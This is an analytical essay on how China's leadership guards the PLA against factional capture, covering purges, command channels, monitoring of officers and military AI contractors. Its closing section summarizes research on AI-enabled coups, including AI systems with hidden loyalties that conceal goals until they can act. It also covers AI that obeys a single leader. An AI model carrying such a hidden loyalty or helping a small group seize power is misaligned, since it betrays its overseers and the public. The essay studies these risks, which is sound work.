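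Counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts, and an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. For a later book, De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents and other sources. She included failed coups as well as successful ones because a study of surviving rulers alone can't show what saved them. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that rival forces breed resentment in the army and make it more likely that a coup attempt will turn into a civil war.

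These findings fit poorly with Capozza's model. If plotters wait until their chances justify the risk, a better defence should produce fewer attempts and leave the success rate near one-half, where Capozza finds it. De Bruin finds fewer successes but no fewer attempts. Perhaps plotters underestimate the resistance they will meet, or they act out of resentment even when their chances are poor.

De Bruin's definition requires a counterweight to be outside military command, so China gave up some of this protection when it put the armed police entirely under the commission. The armed police had been only a partial counterweight, since the commission already shared command of them. But a faction that controlled the commission today could send orders to both the army and the armed police through the same chain. The civilian police and the state security ministry, which have no tanks, are outside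 that chain.

Some protection may remain inside the PLA. The navy and the army have different interests, and Lim notes that leaders can use rivalry between services to learn what each is doing, though this may make them cooperate less well. The theatre commands exist to make the services work together, which probably weakens that check. A single chain therefore protects Xi better against a provincial party boss or a regional general, and worse against a group that already controls the top. It also avoids the resentment that creating a rival force would cause.

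### Premise 3: the chairman can see and command past headquarters

In the fully networked army that the PLA wants, vehicles would report their positions, and software would compare their movements with the exercise schedule. If a theatre commander ordered two brigades towards a city without permission, the software would flag the movement, and the JOCC could call the two brigade commanders directly and tell them to stop. From the call, both men would also learn that Beijing knew, that the chairman was in charge and that other units would hear the same thing. Their estimate of the plot's chances would fall well below the 71 per cent needed for joining to make sense.

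The public record documents only parts of this. By the early 2000s, China's missile force could bypass intermediate headquarters when sending orders, and Snape thinks the reforms gave Xi a more direct channel to the theatre commands. The software that flags unusual movements is extrapolated from the tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied.

A clever commander plotting against Xi would call his troop movement an exercise. Xi is a civilian and depends on officers to tell him whether that is plausible. Im warns that the commission's shrinking may widen the information gap between the chairman and the generals. The best reply is that Xi needs to know much less to stop a plot than to run a war. Because the rules require his approval for troop operations, he mostly needs to know whether a large unit is moving without it. But such a movement could also be routine training, since he presumably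 doesn't approve every brigade's field exercise.

It is also unclear how much of this needs AI. During the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan addressed the country by video call while a television presenter held her phone up to the camera. The attempt had failed by the next day. The call wasn't the only reason, but it let him bypass every headquarters between him and his soldiers with an ordinary phone. A direct channel is also unsafe if the people at the top of it can't be trusted, because brigade commanders who are used to calls from Beijing will probably obey a false one too.

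### Premise 4: AI monitoring makes plotting easier to detect

Plotters have to talk to each other, and each approach to another officer risks exposure. Monitoring increases that risk, so a group may never grow large enough for its members to believe it could succeed. Software could look for officers whose phones are often in the same place at odd hours, for sudden changes in spending, or for appointments that keep going to one general's former subordinates.

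The public evidence that the PLA does this is thin. It consists of one trial and one announced mechanism, plus some civilian projects that show what is possible.

The Rocket Force was testing software that officials could install remotely on soldiers' phones, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese military developing software to tip off authorities*. The software tracked each user's location and alerted the authorities if the user tried to leak classified information. The PLA described it as a safe way for soldiers to use the internet. This is a documented case of the PLA using software to monitor its own personnel automatically, but it was a test with the stated aim of catching leaks, and detecting a leak may need only simple rules. Location data could reveal secret meetings, but no report establishes that anyone used it for that.

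In July 2023, the commission's secretariat called for an early-warning system against corruption in the military. The commission didn't release the full document, according to South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping puts China’s military focus back on toeing Communist Party line*. *China* (2024), an analysis from the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes an algorithm that checks the income, assets and decisions of top officers, but no published text from the commission confirms this. A few days after the announcement, the Equipment Development Department began an investigation into past corruption in procurement. The timing suggests that both were part of one campaign, but the system was probably too new to have produced the leads for the investigation.

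Civilian party bodies have been more open about their plans. In July 2022 an institute in Hefei posted a video of software that watched a party member's reactions as he read party material at a kiosk. The institute said the software would strengthen members' gratitude and obedience to the party, and the video caused a public outcry (VOA, 2022). The video showed only a demonstration, which did not involve soldiers. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that the party's central discipline commission is also promoting big data and AI to find hidden corruption. The military has its own discipline system, which could adopt the same tools and may have done so in secret.

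Even good software would struggle to single out plotters, because they are rare. Suppose ten of 2,000 senior officers are plotting, and a program catches 90 per cent of plotters but also flags 5 per cent of innocent officers. It would flag nine plotters and about 100 innocent officers, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. Xi might find such a program useful even if a democratic army might not, because his inspectors could investigate all 109 officers and would probably find corruption in many of them. Officers who expected that would be careful about whom they socialized with, so the program would deter plots even though most of its alerts were wrong.

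People still have to act on the alerts, and the PLA's watchdogs have a poor record. Xi's reforms were supposed to give him several separate sources of information about his officers. Wuthnow notes that the purges have since reached the leaders of the Political Work Department, the military courts and the commission that oversees military justice, and he sees signs of turmoil in the CMC General Office. He concludes that the PLA's system for policing itself is broken. Only the discipline inspectors escaped the purges, and he worries that so much power will turn them into a vested interest. Giving them better software would increase that power.

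### Premise 5: uncrewed forces have no loyalty to a general

A drone has no patron or career, so it lacks the reasons a colonel may have to follow a disgraced general, such as having been promoted by him or expecting to fall with him. Machines might also ease party leaders' old difficulty of choosing between loyal and experienced officers. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, argues from more than 10,000 PLA appointments that leaders promote loyal officers when they fear threats at home and experienced ones when they fear threats abroad. If more of the fighting force were uncrewed, Xi would have to make that choice for fewer officers.

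A machine can't be loyal to a general, but it can't be loyal to the chairman either. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, which was disobedience from the chairman's point of view. A faction that had seized the chain of command and was sending unlawful orders would also risk refusal by officers like Xu. Using a swarm of drones instead of troops would remove that risk for both the chairman and the faction.

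Uncrewed forces still need soldiers to store, fuel and launch the drones, and those soldiers' officers answer to a general. As long as commanders keep the authority to intervene, as PLA Daily's articles on autonomy describe, a general with drones has much the same opportunity for capture as one with tanks.

The case would be stronger if uncrewed weapons needed a release code from Beijing. Like storing nuclear warheads separately, this would leave a rebellious general with weapons he couldn't use. No public source establishes that the PLA has such a requirement, and commanders would have good reason to object to one, because an enemy could make their weapons unusable by jamming the link. With or without release codes, the difficulty of capture depends much on who controls the software.

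### The removal of Zhang Youxia

In January 2026 Xi moved against Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. Zhang was probably the officer best placed to rally part of the army against the chairman. He was a vice chairman of the commission, the son of a revolutionary hero and one of its few members with long operational experience. There were no credible reports of armed resistance. Fair Observer's *Xi Jinping's China* (2026) describes how fringe media spread rumours of a coup, reports of gunfire and AI-doctored videos of tanks near Beijing.

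Zhang's supporters, if he had any, had nearly eight months to act before the party expelled him. In March, Xi declared that there must be "no one in the military who harbors disloyalty" to the party, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026). Many of Zhang's old colleagues were probably still in their posts in January. Among the officers purged before Zhang, Wuthnow found none who had served with him in the 13th Group Army and only two who had begun their careers in the Shenyang region, which Zhang once commanded.

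Singh's theory helps explain the silence. The announcement of the investigation and PLA Daily's condemnation of Zhang came within hours of each other. Every officer learned that Zhang had fallen and knew that every other officer had learned it too. This time the chairman created that shared knowledge. Snape similarly writes that the party's way of applying its rules gains authority from uncertainty and shock.

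Xi was able to remove Zhang, the army's top general, without provoking a visible fight. This is strong evidence that a vice chairman today lacks the kind of independent power base that Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou had under Hu. It is weaker evidence that capture is harder, because there is no public proof that Zhang ever tried to resist. Xi was also healthy and moved first, whereas a faction would prefer to move when the chairman was ill or cut off. Censors would also try to suppress news of a small mutiny, though a large one would be hard to hide.

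The history of purges offers almost no evidence about AI, because party leaders were removing powerful soldiers long before they had any. Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959, and Deng took Yang Baibing's military posts from him in 1992, and neither man's troops rose to defend him. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's century of purges* attributes this passivity to the PLA's origins as the party's army. In that account, the PLA as an institution has little capacity to organize collective resistance once the party centre turns against an officer, so Xi can purge even trusted lieutenants without a plausible threat of a coup.

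The investigation can be explained without AI. According to Xinhua, the commission's disciplinary and supervisory authority investigated the two generals, and the published summary of its findings doesn't mention software. Wuthnow suggests that inspectors may have started with lower-level aides and worked their way up. Tang describes how the same system expanded by conventional means, such as annual training for newly appointed discipline secretaries at corps level and above.

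To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need cases in which one control changed and the others stayed the same. But Xi tightened the chairman's rules, reorganized the headquarters, strengthened the inspectors and pushed AI in the same army within about a decade. Zhang's fall would be expected whether AI monitoring worked perfectly or didn't exist. An official account of how the investigation began might help, as might a comparison between units with and without monitoring software, but neither is public.

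### The empty commission as a sign of control

In late 2025, when four members remained on the commission, Im argued that Xi was able to empty the other seats because his personal control had grown stronger, binding the leader and the army together as institutions. Some observers instead took the vacancies as a sign that Xi was losing control or that generals were resisting him. Zhang's removal a few weeks later fits Im's reading well, since a chairman who feared his generals would have hesitated to remove the most senior one.

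Since Mao's time the party has given its leader exclusive authority over the army, which Im thinks has helped keep conflicts within the elite from turning violent. If only one man can lawfully call out the troops, his rivals have to fight with votes, investigations and rumours. The drawback, in Im's view, is that the leader may use the army to stay in power.

Wuthnow agrees that Xi is in firm control in one sense, since neither Jiang nor Hu could easily have punished so many senior officers. But he also sees the purges as a sign of Xi's limits. Xi had warned his officers about corruption for years and had made examples of Guo and Xu, but the men he later promoted ignored him. Xi can remove any general he suspects, which matters most for preventing capture, but he can't make the rest behave as he wants when he isn't watching them.

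The protection also depends heavily on Xi. Im attributes China's fairly orderly succession after Mao's death largely to Deng, who already had influence in the military, and notes that even Deng needed a risky war with Vietnam to secure his hold on the army. Xi has made himself harder to challenge by removing generals with that kind of standing, but they were also the people most able to hold the army together if he died suddenly.

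## The offices that can speak in the chairman's name

With those generals gone, a few offices in Beijing handle most communication between Xi and the army. The argument against a centralized chain of command starts with these offices, because if every major order needs one man's approval, the people who decide what he reads or tell the army what he said have power that no rule gives them. Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou had this power as vice chairmen under Hu Jintao. The current rules make it harder for a vice chairman to gain but may make it easier for a secretary.

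It matters whether a theatre commander can tell the chairman's own words from someone else's version of them. In Mao's last year, even the Politburo had trouble with this. Mao's speech was so slurred that attendants had to interpret it, and his nephew Mao Yuanxin carried his instructions to Politburo meetings. After Mao died in September 1976, the Gang of Four publicized what they called his last instruction, to act according to the principles laid down. Hua Guofeng, his successor, had a note in Mao's handwriting that was worded slightly differently, and on 2 October he objected that three characters in their version were wrong. Guards arrested the Gang of Four on 6 October.

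### The secretariat

The CMC General Office is in the best position to influence Xi, because it brings him the commission's documents and passes on his decisions. Without forging a signature, its director could hold back a report for a day or summarize a theatre commander's objection so mildly that Xi misses it. The director has no authority to command troops, and anything issued in the commission's name needs Xi's signature. But Xi signs so many documents that he might not notice an extra clause in a long one.

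The two most recent directors named in public reports are Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang. Both were among the 16 military figures whose expulsion from the party the October plenum confirmed, according to 愛傳媒's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Morris, M’Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, give the same two names and mention no successor. Someone is presumably running the office, but outsiders don't know who.

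Zhong joined Xi's staff in Zhejiang province as a civilian aide after Xi arrived there in 2002, and followed him to Shanghai and then Beijing. According to an August 2026 account in 愛傳媒, Xi moved him into the General Office in 2013 as a deputy director who also ran the chairman's personal office. For a time he also oversaw anti-corruption work inside the commission. The US National Defense University's press described him as Xi's most important "eyes and ears" in the military.

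He became director in 2017 by that account, or in 2018 according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. He left in 2024 and became a lieutenant general that year, despite having no military experience. He later served as political commissar of the National Defense University. He began to disappear from public view in autumn 2025, and in August 2026 he lost his seat in the legislature, along with Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

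Analysts can only guess why Zhong was removed. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA China analyst, called it surprising but thought it fitted Xi's habit of purging even men he had seemed to trust. The political scientist Victor Shih pointed to corruption, since the commission controls an enormous procurement budget.

Zhong's fall is good evidence that running the secretariat gives an official little protection from a healthy chairman. But if Zhong deserved his expulsion, an unfit man may have handled the chairman's papers for years before anyone stopped him, even though Xi had worked with him for two decades and chose him for this kind of job. No public evidence suggests that Zhong or Fang ever altered or withheld an order.

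### The duty officers and the planners

The duty staff of the Joint Operations Command Center (JOCC) have less influence over what Xi decides, but they have a faster channel to the forces. An officer on the night shift could send a theatre command a false order, withhold a real one or keep an alarming report from reaching senior officers. Xi is the centre's commander-in-chief, but the military analyst Andrei Chang, whom Mulvenon cites, didn't think the title meant he would run the PLA day to day. It is unclear who manages the centre in Xi's absence. Its executive deputy director was among the purged officers who had once served under He Weidong.

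Video links provide a check on the duty staff. When Xi visited the centre in April 2016, he sat in the commander-in-chief's seat and took reports from all five theatre commanders on screen. A commander who doubts a message could ask to see the chairman, though he might be afraid to ask, or the chairman might be asleep. A convincing fake of Xi's face and voice would weaken this check, and so would a duty officer who falsely claimed that the link was down. Each shift presumably has several officers and keeps a log, so an officer acting alone would have to fool his colleagues or finish before they noticed.

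The Joint Staff Department seems to have no permanent chief. Lim wrote in August 2026 that the post was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, and the October plenum didn't fill the commission seat that normally comes with it. Wei (2026), in *What a seating chart reveals about the future of China’s military leadership*, reports that Lieutenant General Zhu Chuansheng, one of the deputy chiefs, sat in the same row as the defence minister at a party gala in late June, but in a place that suggested a lower rank than the others there. The seating plan is weak evidence and doesn't establish that Zhu is running the department.

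Planners have influence because they choose which options Xi sees. They can also issue documents in the department's name without Xi's signature on matters that aren't major. They can't lawfully deploy the fleet by themselves, and if the JOCC has left the department, they no longer control the channel that carries orders either. The theatres have their own planners, who might notice a strange plan. An acting chief who wants the permanent job has strong reason to please Xi, so he is unlikely to plot or to give Xi unwelcome advice.

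### The inspectors and the last vice chairman

The military discipline commission can remove officers who command troops, although it can't move troops itself. Zhang Shuguang heads both it and the Central Military Commission's commission of supervision, according to Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026). If his inspectors wanted to help a faction, they could open files on its rivals and discard the files on its members. They could also time an arrest to leave a headquarters without a commander when it needed one.

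The inspectors need permission to investigate the army's most senior officers. The party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission approved the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, Xinhua reported, and the suspected crimes were then to go to military prosecutors. But Xi has to judge such requests largely on evidence the inspectors collected, and the prosecutors answer to the same commission.

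Caixin noted in July 2026 that Zhang Shengmin had remained chief inspector for months after he became vice chairman, until Xi separated the two jobs. Xi may have thought it dangerous for one man to hold both, or the change may have been a routine handover.

As vice chairman, Zhang Shengmin still outranks every other officer. He is also the only serving general on the Politburo, as Morris and colleagues point out, so he would be the only soldier present if its members had to discuss the army without Xi. He can telephone a theatre commander on his own, and the commander would probably take the call. But Xi's limits on meetings and travel apply to Zhang too. Lim adds that Zhang has never commanded troops in the field, so he probably has few followers among the officers who do.

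Zhang has no fellow vice chairman to compete with him or notice what he is doing. He may remain the only vice chairman for most of another year, since NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) puts the announcement of a new commission in autumn 2027.

### Eight plotters or forty

None of these offices could do much alone for long, but a few people spread across several of them could do more, and they would need far fewer accomplices than plotters in the field would.

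Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot in the field needs forty people, including commanders, commissars and staff officers in several theatres, while a plot at the centre needs eight: two officials in the General Office, three duty officers at the JOCC, a planner, an inspector and the vice chairman. Each plotter has the same probability *p* of exposure, independently of the others, and a single exposure ruins the plot. A plot of *n* people then stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

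If *p* is 5 per cent, the probability that forty people keep their secret is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, and for eight people it is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. Centralizing the chain makes secrecy about five times as likely, only because fewer people need to take part.

Better monitoring reduces the advantage of a smaller plot by raising *p*, the chance that each plotter gives it away. The eight are no safer than the forty were when (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.95⁴⁰, which gives 1 − *p* = 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Monitoring therefore has to raise each plotter's risk from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent, more than fourfold, just to cancel the effect of the smaller plot. If the same monitoring also covered the field, forty people there would have almost no chance of keeping a plot secret, and a faction would have even more reason to work through the centre.

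Secrecy also depends on how long the planning takes. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan each month, eight people planning for six months have only about a 9 per cent chance of keeping it secret, which is lower than the chance for forty people planning for one month.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because inspectors tend to investigate whole networks. Suppose inspectors examine the group only one time in ten, and each plotter then has a 50 per cent chance of exposure. Each person's overall risk is still 5 per cent, but both plots now stay secret about 90 per cent of the time, because secrecy depends almost entirely on whether inspectors examine the group. Both plots are much safer than the formula implied, and the small one has lost almost all of its advantage.

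Other kinds of dependence again favour the small plot. If plots leak through conversations, the risk depends on the number of pairs who might talk, which is 28 for eight people and 780 for forty. Eight officials who work together also have innocent reasons to talk every day, unlike a brigade commander who keeps calling another theatre. If the inspector among the eight can steer investigations away from the others, everyone's risk falls together. At 1 per cent each, the plot would have a 92 per cent chance of staying secret. But the people around the chairman are probably among the most closely watched in the country, so their risk may start well above 5 per cent.

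Even with perfect secrecy, the eight would still need the army to act on what they sent.

### Twelve hours without the chairman

In a hypothetical crisis, Chinese and American destroyers are shadowing each other east of Taiwan when Xi collapses at eight in the evening and can't speak for twelve hours. His doctors and bodyguards know, and so does the director of the General Office, who had come with papers to sign.

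At nine the Eastern Theatre asks the JOCC whether its ships may fire if the Americans come any closer. The chairman must approve troop operations, so the JOCC passes the question to the director. If he tells the truth, the JOCC, the theatre and soon many others will know that nobody is in charge. He could instead reply that the chairman has seen the request and wants the ships to wait, or that the chairman has approved it.

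Falsely telling the ships to wait is much easier than falsely giving them permission to fire. A cautious chairman might well have told them to wait, and if Xi recovers, the director can defend the order as prudent. False permission to fire could start a war, and the theatre command would probably want it confirmed. The people around an absent chairman therefore have more power to hold forces back than to send them into action. That may be fortunate in this crisis, but it would be less so if the theatre command had asked to bring the ships home, or if a loyal general had asked whether to send troops to protect Xi.

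The harm that a twelve-hour absence can do depends on what Xi approved beforehand. If the destroyers already have clear instructions on when to fire, their captains can follow them and may never notice that he is missing. If he has kept the decision for himself, the theatre command needs an answer that nobody else can lawfully give. A chairman who reserves more decisions gives his staff more opportunities to use his silence.

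### What the rules provide if he can't act

The published rules contain no procedure for a chairman's incapacity. Article 93 of the constitution, as Mulvenon quotes it, gives the state commission a chairman, vice chairmen and members, and puts the chairman in charge. It doesn't set the number of members, and Mulvenon thinks the wording is flexible enough to allow a single vice chairman, so a commission of two is probably lawful. But the article doesn't provide for an acting chairman or give anyone the power to declare the chairman unfit. Under the American constitution's Twenty-fifth Amendment, by contrast, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president then takes over immediately.

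The unpublished Work Rules might contain more. Snape reports that under the rules, vice chairmen "assist the work of the Chairman", and the chairman can delegate one of them to chair a meeting. He couldn't delegate anything while unconscious, but Xi may have already signed a standing delegation for emergencies. He would have good reason to keep it secret, and there is no public evidence of one.

Without such a document, Zhang Shengmin could presumably continue daily business and make sure officers carried out orders Xi had already approved. He couldn't lawfully approve a new operation, appoint a theatre commander or issue a document in the commission's name. He also couldn't claim to act as a committee, since he would be acting alone.

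The lawful remedy is for the Central Committee to choose a new chairman for the party commission and for the National People's Congress to elect him to the state commission, but both are large bodies that take time to assemble. The party charter also makes Xi, as general secretary, responsible for convening the Politburo and its Standing Committee. The other leaders would surely meet anyway, and most officers would probably accept their decision, since the party commands the army. But they would be improvising, and they would depend on whoever told them about Xi's condition. If the director waited until morning to call them, or called only some of them, he would influence the choice of the next chairman without issuing an order.

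For a while in 2026 it was unclear who still belonged to the commission. The Express Tribune (2026) noted in late August that the legislature had removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state commission, but that nobody had publicly removed them from the party commission. Neither man was in a position to use the ambiguity, though a vice chairman who was merely out of favour might have been.

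### Two orders in one name

An officer might now have to choose between two conflicting accounts of what Xi wants. Before Xi's reforms, the choice might have been between a party chairman and a state chairman who disagreed, but Xi now holds both posts.

Suppose that at six in the morning the Eastern Theatre receives a document from the General Office, with Xi's signature, ordering the destroyers back to port. Twenty minutes later the JOCC tells the theatre over a secure line that the commander-in-chief wants the destroyers to hold their position.

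Both orders look valid. The document satisfies the signing rule, while the JOCC's order is more recent and comes through the combat chain of command. No published rule ranks one above the other. The theatre commander may prefer the JOCC's order because he deals with the JOCC every day, while his commissar may trust the signed document. The two men share authority, so the conflict in Beijing now divides their headquarters too. The reporting rules encourage them to request instructions, but they would probably be asking one of the two offices that issued the conflicting orders.

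They would be sensible to choose whichever option is easier to undo. The two men would probably hold the ships in position, because they could still send them home an hour later but couldn't get them back quickly once they had gone. Anyone in Beijing who understood this could exploit it. A faction that wanted the destroyers to stay could send a false message, which would only need to make the theatre command unsure about the real one.

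Conflicting orders are dangerous in a war, but the possibility of them makes it harder for a faction to seize command. A faction that controls only the General Office can't be sure that the JOCC won't contradict it, and a contradiction would alert the theatre to trouble in Beijing. The chairman therefore has a reason to keep two separate channels to his forces, even if this slows orders somewhat. If nearly all urgent orders now go through the JOCC, a genuine order is less likely to contradict a false one.

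### Whether anyone would obey

Officers obey the director of the General Office because they believe that Xi stands behind him. Once they learn that Xi is unconscious, they no longer have a reason to obey the director. This is a serious objection to the whole argument about gatekeepers, because an office with no legitimacy of its own may lose its power just when it tries to use that power openly.

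The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 supports the objection. The plotters isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and announced that he was too ill to govern. They had a stronger legal justification than a Chinese secretariat would have, because the Soviet constitution let the vice president take over from a president who couldn't serve, and the vice president was one of the plotters. But many people didn't believe Gorbachev was ill, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

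Chinese officers also receive constant instruction that would justify refusing a secretary. Mulvenon cites a November 2017 article in a Central Party School journal that lists what officers must never allow, including unauthorized decisions. In November 2026 a team of lecturers toured the theatres and services. Their 37 lectures and 41 discussion sessions directly reached more than 101,000 people, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The same report says the PLA is further implementing the chairman responsibility system at all levels.

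But an officer who has learned these lessons will also promptly carry out anything that appears to come from Xi. He has grounds to refuse only once he knows that Xi is absent, and the gatekeepers are best able to hide that. Suspicion may not be enough, because an officer who disobeys on a hunch and is wrong has defied the chairman. He would want to know that other officers suspected the same thing, but asking them is risky. Gatekeepers who need only a few hours might finish before anyone dared to act. If they only want to block an order, they don't need legitimacy, because they can keep it from reaching the officers who would carry it out.

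They can also find a partner who has some legitimacy. The guards who arrested the Gang of Four were acting for Premier Hua Guofeng and Marshal Ye Jianying. Today the partner might be Zhang Shengmin or a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Officers would be more willing to obey such a partner, but he would be one more person who could expose the plot, and he would probably expect to be in charge afterwards.

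Without a partner, the offices around Xi could probably delay or mislead the army for hours or perhaps days, but would struggle to command it for weeks. That judgement assumes that people receive the orders and can hesitate over them. A drone or message server that accepts any order with a valid code doesn't check whether the chairman was able to give it, so an office without legitimacy would face less resistance in a chain of command with fewer people.

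## The engineers and operators who run the systems

The people who issue the codes that a drone or message server accepts, and who keep the server running, are mostly junior officers, civilian engineers or company employees, far removed from the chairman. A technician still has some effective control if he can decide whether an order arrives, what a commander sees on his screen or what a machine does when it has no instructions. A captain who manages the logins for a theatre's command system could lock out a general, at least until someone found another administrator.

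Signals troops had part of this power long before AI, since a telephone exchange operator could always disconnect a call. With AI, an engineer who adjusts a model also changes the advice that all its users get. Few of them could tell, so they are less able to challenge the change than colleagues are to challenge a staff officer who slants his advice.

### Who builds and maintains the software

Operators in the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's communications, are the closest to live orders. They could delay a message within minutes, though encryption probably stops them from reading most of what they transmit.

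The military's research bodies have their influence much earlier, when the PLA decides what to develop and how to test it. One of them, the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, is responsible for driving innovation. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that it was once part of the armaments department and is now a separate body under the CMC.

Companies and universities build much of the PLA's AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA publicly awarded in 2023 and 2024, and 1,560 organizations that won at least one. Of the 338 that won two or more, 243 were companies that don't report any state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies won larger contracts,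 and received about 63 per cent of the money that went to the 338, counting only contracts whose notices give a price.

The top state company was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which won 90 contracts. It advertises command and surveillance systems for the army, navy and air force, and a joint command-and-control system. Its research institute in Nanjing calls itself China's first for command automation and sells products meant to help with military decisions. The institute won only five of the contracts, but one, worth $5.1 million, was for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. Another was for modules to integrate such applications, and the company that integrates a command system has more influence over it than the maker of any one part.

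Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA turned to commercial firms because state conglomerates had struggled to develop the technology it needed. The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, signed 14 contracts to develop or maintain AI-related systems in the same two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons at sea.

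These records show who won the contracts, but not who has administrator access after delivery. Outsiders cannot tell which company or unit maintains the software in the JOCC.

### Purges among the builders

Since 2023 many people at the top of these organizations have lost their positions or honours. Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and former head of the Science and Technology Commission, specializes in command-and-control information systems, according to Caixin's Chinese-language report. In August 2026 his name disappeared from the membership list of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported that his predecessor, Liu Guozhi, had also lost his academy title and that neither removal was officially announced. Liu had been a prominent advocate of intelligentization. Ju Qiansheng, a former commander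 of the Strategic Support Force and its network troops, lost his seat in the legislature in August 2026 as well, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) reported in March that the academy had removed Wu Manqing, a former general manager of CETC. The chairmen of the missile maker CASC and the arms maker Norinco lost their seats on China's top political advisory body in December 2023 (Hong Kong Free Press, *China ousts defence firm executives from top political body*, 2023). A former chairman of the state aviation company AVIC lost his seat in the legislature in February 2026 (Caixin, *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature*, 2026). Four of the five leading state suppliers that McFaul and colleagues name have had a present or former chief removed from one of these bodies.

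Nothing public suggests that any of these men tampered with a command system, and corruption in procurement is a likelier reason for their fall. The purges are good evidence that running a laboratory or an arms company gives little protection from Xi. They don't establish that he controls the technical work, because chief executives seldom work on the code and their companies' software stays in use after they are gone. Each purge may also leave fewer senior people who understand the systems well enough to check them.

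### Three ways AI could help a few people take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, which they said in April 2025 was far beyond existing capabilities. AI has improved a great deal since then, but two of their three mechanisms also need governments or armed forces to deploy such AI, and the public record doesn't show that the PLA has done so on a large scale. They designed their remedies for democracies, though they think the danger exists in autocracies too.

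#### AI that is loyal to one leader

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse him. If AI systems replaced enough of them and obeyed him even when he broke the rules, that check would disappear. The machines wouldn't have to make up the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

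Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the designers train the robots to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. A Chinese engineer would find the question easier, because the chairman responsibility system already gives the chairman the final say. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but the PLA's doctrine requires one person to have that much control.

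While a lawful chairman is alive and well, sending out drones that obey only him wouldn't be factional capture, because he is using his own army and the drones would be useless to a faction. But the drones identify him only by an account or a code, which an administrator has to change when the chairmanship passes to someone else. If the Central Committee chose one man and the administrator's superiors preferred another, the drones might obey the wrong one until somebody overruled the administrator.

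#### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it seems to serve the PLA but secretly works for someone else. A faction could use such a system only if someone with enough influence over its development built in the loyalty, the PLA's tests missed it, and the PLA then relied on the system for something important. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to build in a hidden loyalty, though an official or a foreign government might try. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues still considered this deception basic and easy to discover, but they expect it to become harder to catch as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people will be there to notice.

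Testing may be a weak point for the PLA. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI, many of them by PLA officers and defence engineers. The writers worried about systems they couldn't trust, and about weak standards, testing and evaluation. The PLA may have improved since then, but contracts that allow three to six months for the whole job leave little time for careful tests.

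The PLA also builds on models trained by outside companies. It sought servers that could run the commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Once the PLA runs its own copy of a model on an isolated network, the company that supplied the model cannot give it orders. However, a PLA tester who wanted to know how the model came to behave as it does would need records that the company holds.

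There is no public evidence that anyone in China has tried to build a hidden loyalty into a military AI system, and much of the PLA's software, such as a program that predicts when a pump will fail, is too simple to contain one. The people responsible would also have to keep their secret for years, which is much harder than keeping it for the single month in the earlier calculation about plotters. These objections are strong for the tools in the public tenders but weaker for a general-purpose model that many offices use for many tasks. Even in such a model, an ordinary defect is far more likely than a hidden loyalty to cause bad advice.

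#### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else, if that AI could plan a seizure of power or hack other networks and nobody else had anything good enough to stop it. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. They add that senior people can demand unrestricted access for themselves and direct more computing power to their own projects.

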